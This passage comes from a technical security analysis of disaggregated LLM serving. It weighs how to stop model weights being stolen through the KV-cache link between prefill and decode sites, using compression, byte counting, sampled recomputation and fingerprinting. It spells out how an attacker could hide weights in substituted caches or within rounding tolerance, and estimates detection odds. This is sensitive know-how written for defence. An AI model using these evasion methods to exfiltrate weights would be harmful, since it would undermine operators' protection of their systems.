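*VeriCache* (2026) avoids the loss of accuracy in a different way. The model drafts several tokens from a compressed cache, then checks them against the full one. In principle, the prefill site could keep the full cache and send only the compressed copy to the decode site for drafting. Each check would need a round trip between the sites, and the prefill site would have to do part of the decode work. VeriCache's checks concern the quality of answers, and it was not designed as a defense against theft.

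Compression alone can't bring Moonshot's traffic under 100 GB a day. The traffic would have to shrink 1,400-fold, and storing the cache in 2-bit numbers shrinks it eightfold at most. The text of all the long prompts would fit, at only about 12 GB a day. But a decode site that receives the prompt instead of the cache has to run prefill itself, so the operator is back to running both phases at each site.

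A smaller cache is still useful as a supporting measure because it lets the operator install a 25 Gbps link instead of a 100 Gbps one and leaves fewer bits in which to hide data. For security, a fixed number of bits per entry is better than compression whose output size varies with the content, because an auditor can predict the size of each transfer.

### Checking the size of the traffic

An operator can also try to verify that the link carries only real KV caches. The easiest check is to compare the number of bytes sent with the number the prompts should produce. A router outside the attacker's control logs the number of tokens in each prompt, and a device on the link can count the bytes that cross it. For Moonshot's model, a prompt with 44,000 new tokens should produce about 0.95 GB of KV cache.

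This catches an attacker who uses the link's spare capacity. With 13 Gbps of legitimate traffic on a 100 Gbps link, any large extra transfer would stand out.

It doesn't catch an attacker who replaces a real cache with weights of the same size. Replacing other users' caches would ruin their answers and attract attention, but the attacker can submit long prompts as an ordinary customer, replace the caches those prompts produce, and ignore the answers. About 1,050 prompts of average length would produce enough cache traffic to hide the full 1 TB. At the link's normal rate of cache traffic, the transfer would take 11 minutes.

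### Checking the content by recomputation

A stronger check recomputes a sample of the caches, as an operator can also do for a cache store:

1. A device on the link, before the encryption, copies a random sample of caches.
2. An isolated server with its own copy of the weights takes the matching prompts from the router's log and runs prefill on them.
3. The server compares its keys and values with the copied ones, allowing for small numerical differences.
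4. If a cache differs by more than the tolerance, the device shuts the link.

Checking prefills takes a moderate amount of extra computing. Rinberg and colleagues can verify output tokens much faster than decode produced them, because prefill can check an entire answer at once. Checking a prefill, however, takes as much work as the original. In Moonshot's case, four eight-GPU servers handle all the long prompts, so a fifth server could recompute a quarter of them.

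Random sampling works well against crude substitution. An attacker who has compressed the weights to 144 GB needs about 152 false caches to send them. If the operator checks 1% of caches, there is a 22% chance of missing all 152. If it checks 25%, that chance is practically zero. But 152 caches cross in about a minute and a half, so the link has to shut automatically when a check fails. The device should also hold back each sampled cache until it passes, which would delay those users by a few seconds.

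Hiding a little data in every cache is harder to detect, because the check has to tolerate rounding differences between GPUs and an attacker can encode data within that tolerance. To make the theft of 1 TB take at least 30 days, the check would have to limit hidden data to 33 GB a day. That is 0.024% of the traffic, or about one hidden bit per 260 cache entries.

Rinberg's team limited hidden data in output tokens to less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity. Moonshot's KV traffic is a much larger channel, and the same percentage of it would be 0.7 TB a day, enough to send out the whole model in about a day and a half. To make the theft take 30 days, a KV-cache check would have to be about 20 times stricter than the token check, or nearly 150 times stricter if the attacker compresses the weights to 144 GB.

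The operator could reduce the tolerance by making prefill exactly reproducible. The checking server would need to use the same type of chip and perform every operation in the same order. It could then reject a cache that differed by even a single bit. This would probably slow prefill, and it would require the operator to control the software closely at both ends.

### What researchers have tested

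No published work appears to have demonstrated recomputation as a defense against weights hidden in KV caches, though several related methods address different problems.

*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes computing a hash of each block when the server creates it and checking the hash whenever a request reuses the block. This detects changes made after that, but a block that contained weights from the start would pass because its hash would match. The paper reports finding no earlier proposal for checking the integrity of cached keys and values while a system is running.

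VeilKV, a method from *When Shuffling Fails* (2026), encrypts caches and authenticates them before use. It rejects a cache with altered bytes, missing data or the wrong model, owner or request number. These checks help against tampering in transit, but they don't constrain a compromised prefill server that has the keys, since it can authenticate any data it sends.

*KVMARK* (2026) comes closer to checking the content. It adds a faint secret pattern to the caches that AI agents pass to one another, and changing a cache disturbs its pattern. In 500 trials, an attacker without the key did little better than chance at finding which cache dimensions carried the pattern. But the server that creates the cache has to add the pattern, so an attacker who controls that server could add it to false data.

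Methods for fingerprinting a model's activations may be the best starting point. Rinberg and colleagues describe Activation-DiFR, which uses random projections to reduce activations to short fingerprints. It can detect from as few as two tokens that a provider has secretly run a model in 4-bit precision. They warn that matching fingerprints show only that a text is consistent with the model, not that the model generated it.

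The operator needs to establish that a KV cache is consistent with the prompt. The trusted device would have to compute the fingerprint from the bytes that cross the link, because a compromised server could otherwise send the fingerprint of the correct cache with a false cache. Researchers would then have to measure how much data an attacker could hide without noticeably changing the fingerprint. Detecting a model in 4-bit precision is much easier than detecting one altered bit in every 260 numbers.

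Until someone publishes such measurements, an operator can use recomputation to catch crude theft and software faults, but it is too weak to justify leaving the machine at the far end uncapped.

### The SL5 ban and the efficiency gain

The SL5 draft would rule out Moonshot's arrangement for a protected model, because each cluster would need its own Weight Enclave and the draft bans network links between enclaves.

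The ban has good reasons behind it. A link gives an intruder at one site a path to the other, and encryption may not stop a state that taps a long cable. The ban is also easy to audit, because an inspector only has to confirm that no cable exists.

But 15% more throughput for the same money is substantial for a company that spends billions of dollars on hardware. In Moonshot's calculation, the average wait for the first token was also half that of the uniform cluster. Two sites that share one tight total cap can protect the weights as well as a single site, if the encryption holds and the operator defends both equally well.

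The ban seems worth the modeled 15% loss for a model that the most capable states would try to steal. An operator can probably recover part of that loss by putting different chips in one building. A single zone across two nearby sites is a reasonable choice if the model faces only criminals and ordinary intruders.

### Choosing an arrangement

| Situation | Recommended arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
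| The model's weights are public | Use the link, with encryption | Only the users' data needs protection |
| Different chips can share a building | One site, one zone, one cap | Most of the efficiency without a long link |
| The model has full attention in every layer | One site | Each prefill server may produce 30 to 60 Gbps of cache |
| Hybrid model at two sites under one operator, no state-level threat | One zone with encryption devices at both ends and a cap on all other exits | Answers are small even though the caches are large |
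| Hybrid model at two sites, state-level threat | Both phases at each site, no link | Nobody knows whether a long encrypted link is safe enough |
| Another company runs the far end and accepts a cap and inspections | One zone, with jointly controlled equipment at every exit | The other company's machines hold the weights |
| The far end has exits that the operator can't cap | No link and no weights there | Neither compression nor current checks can make up for an open exit |
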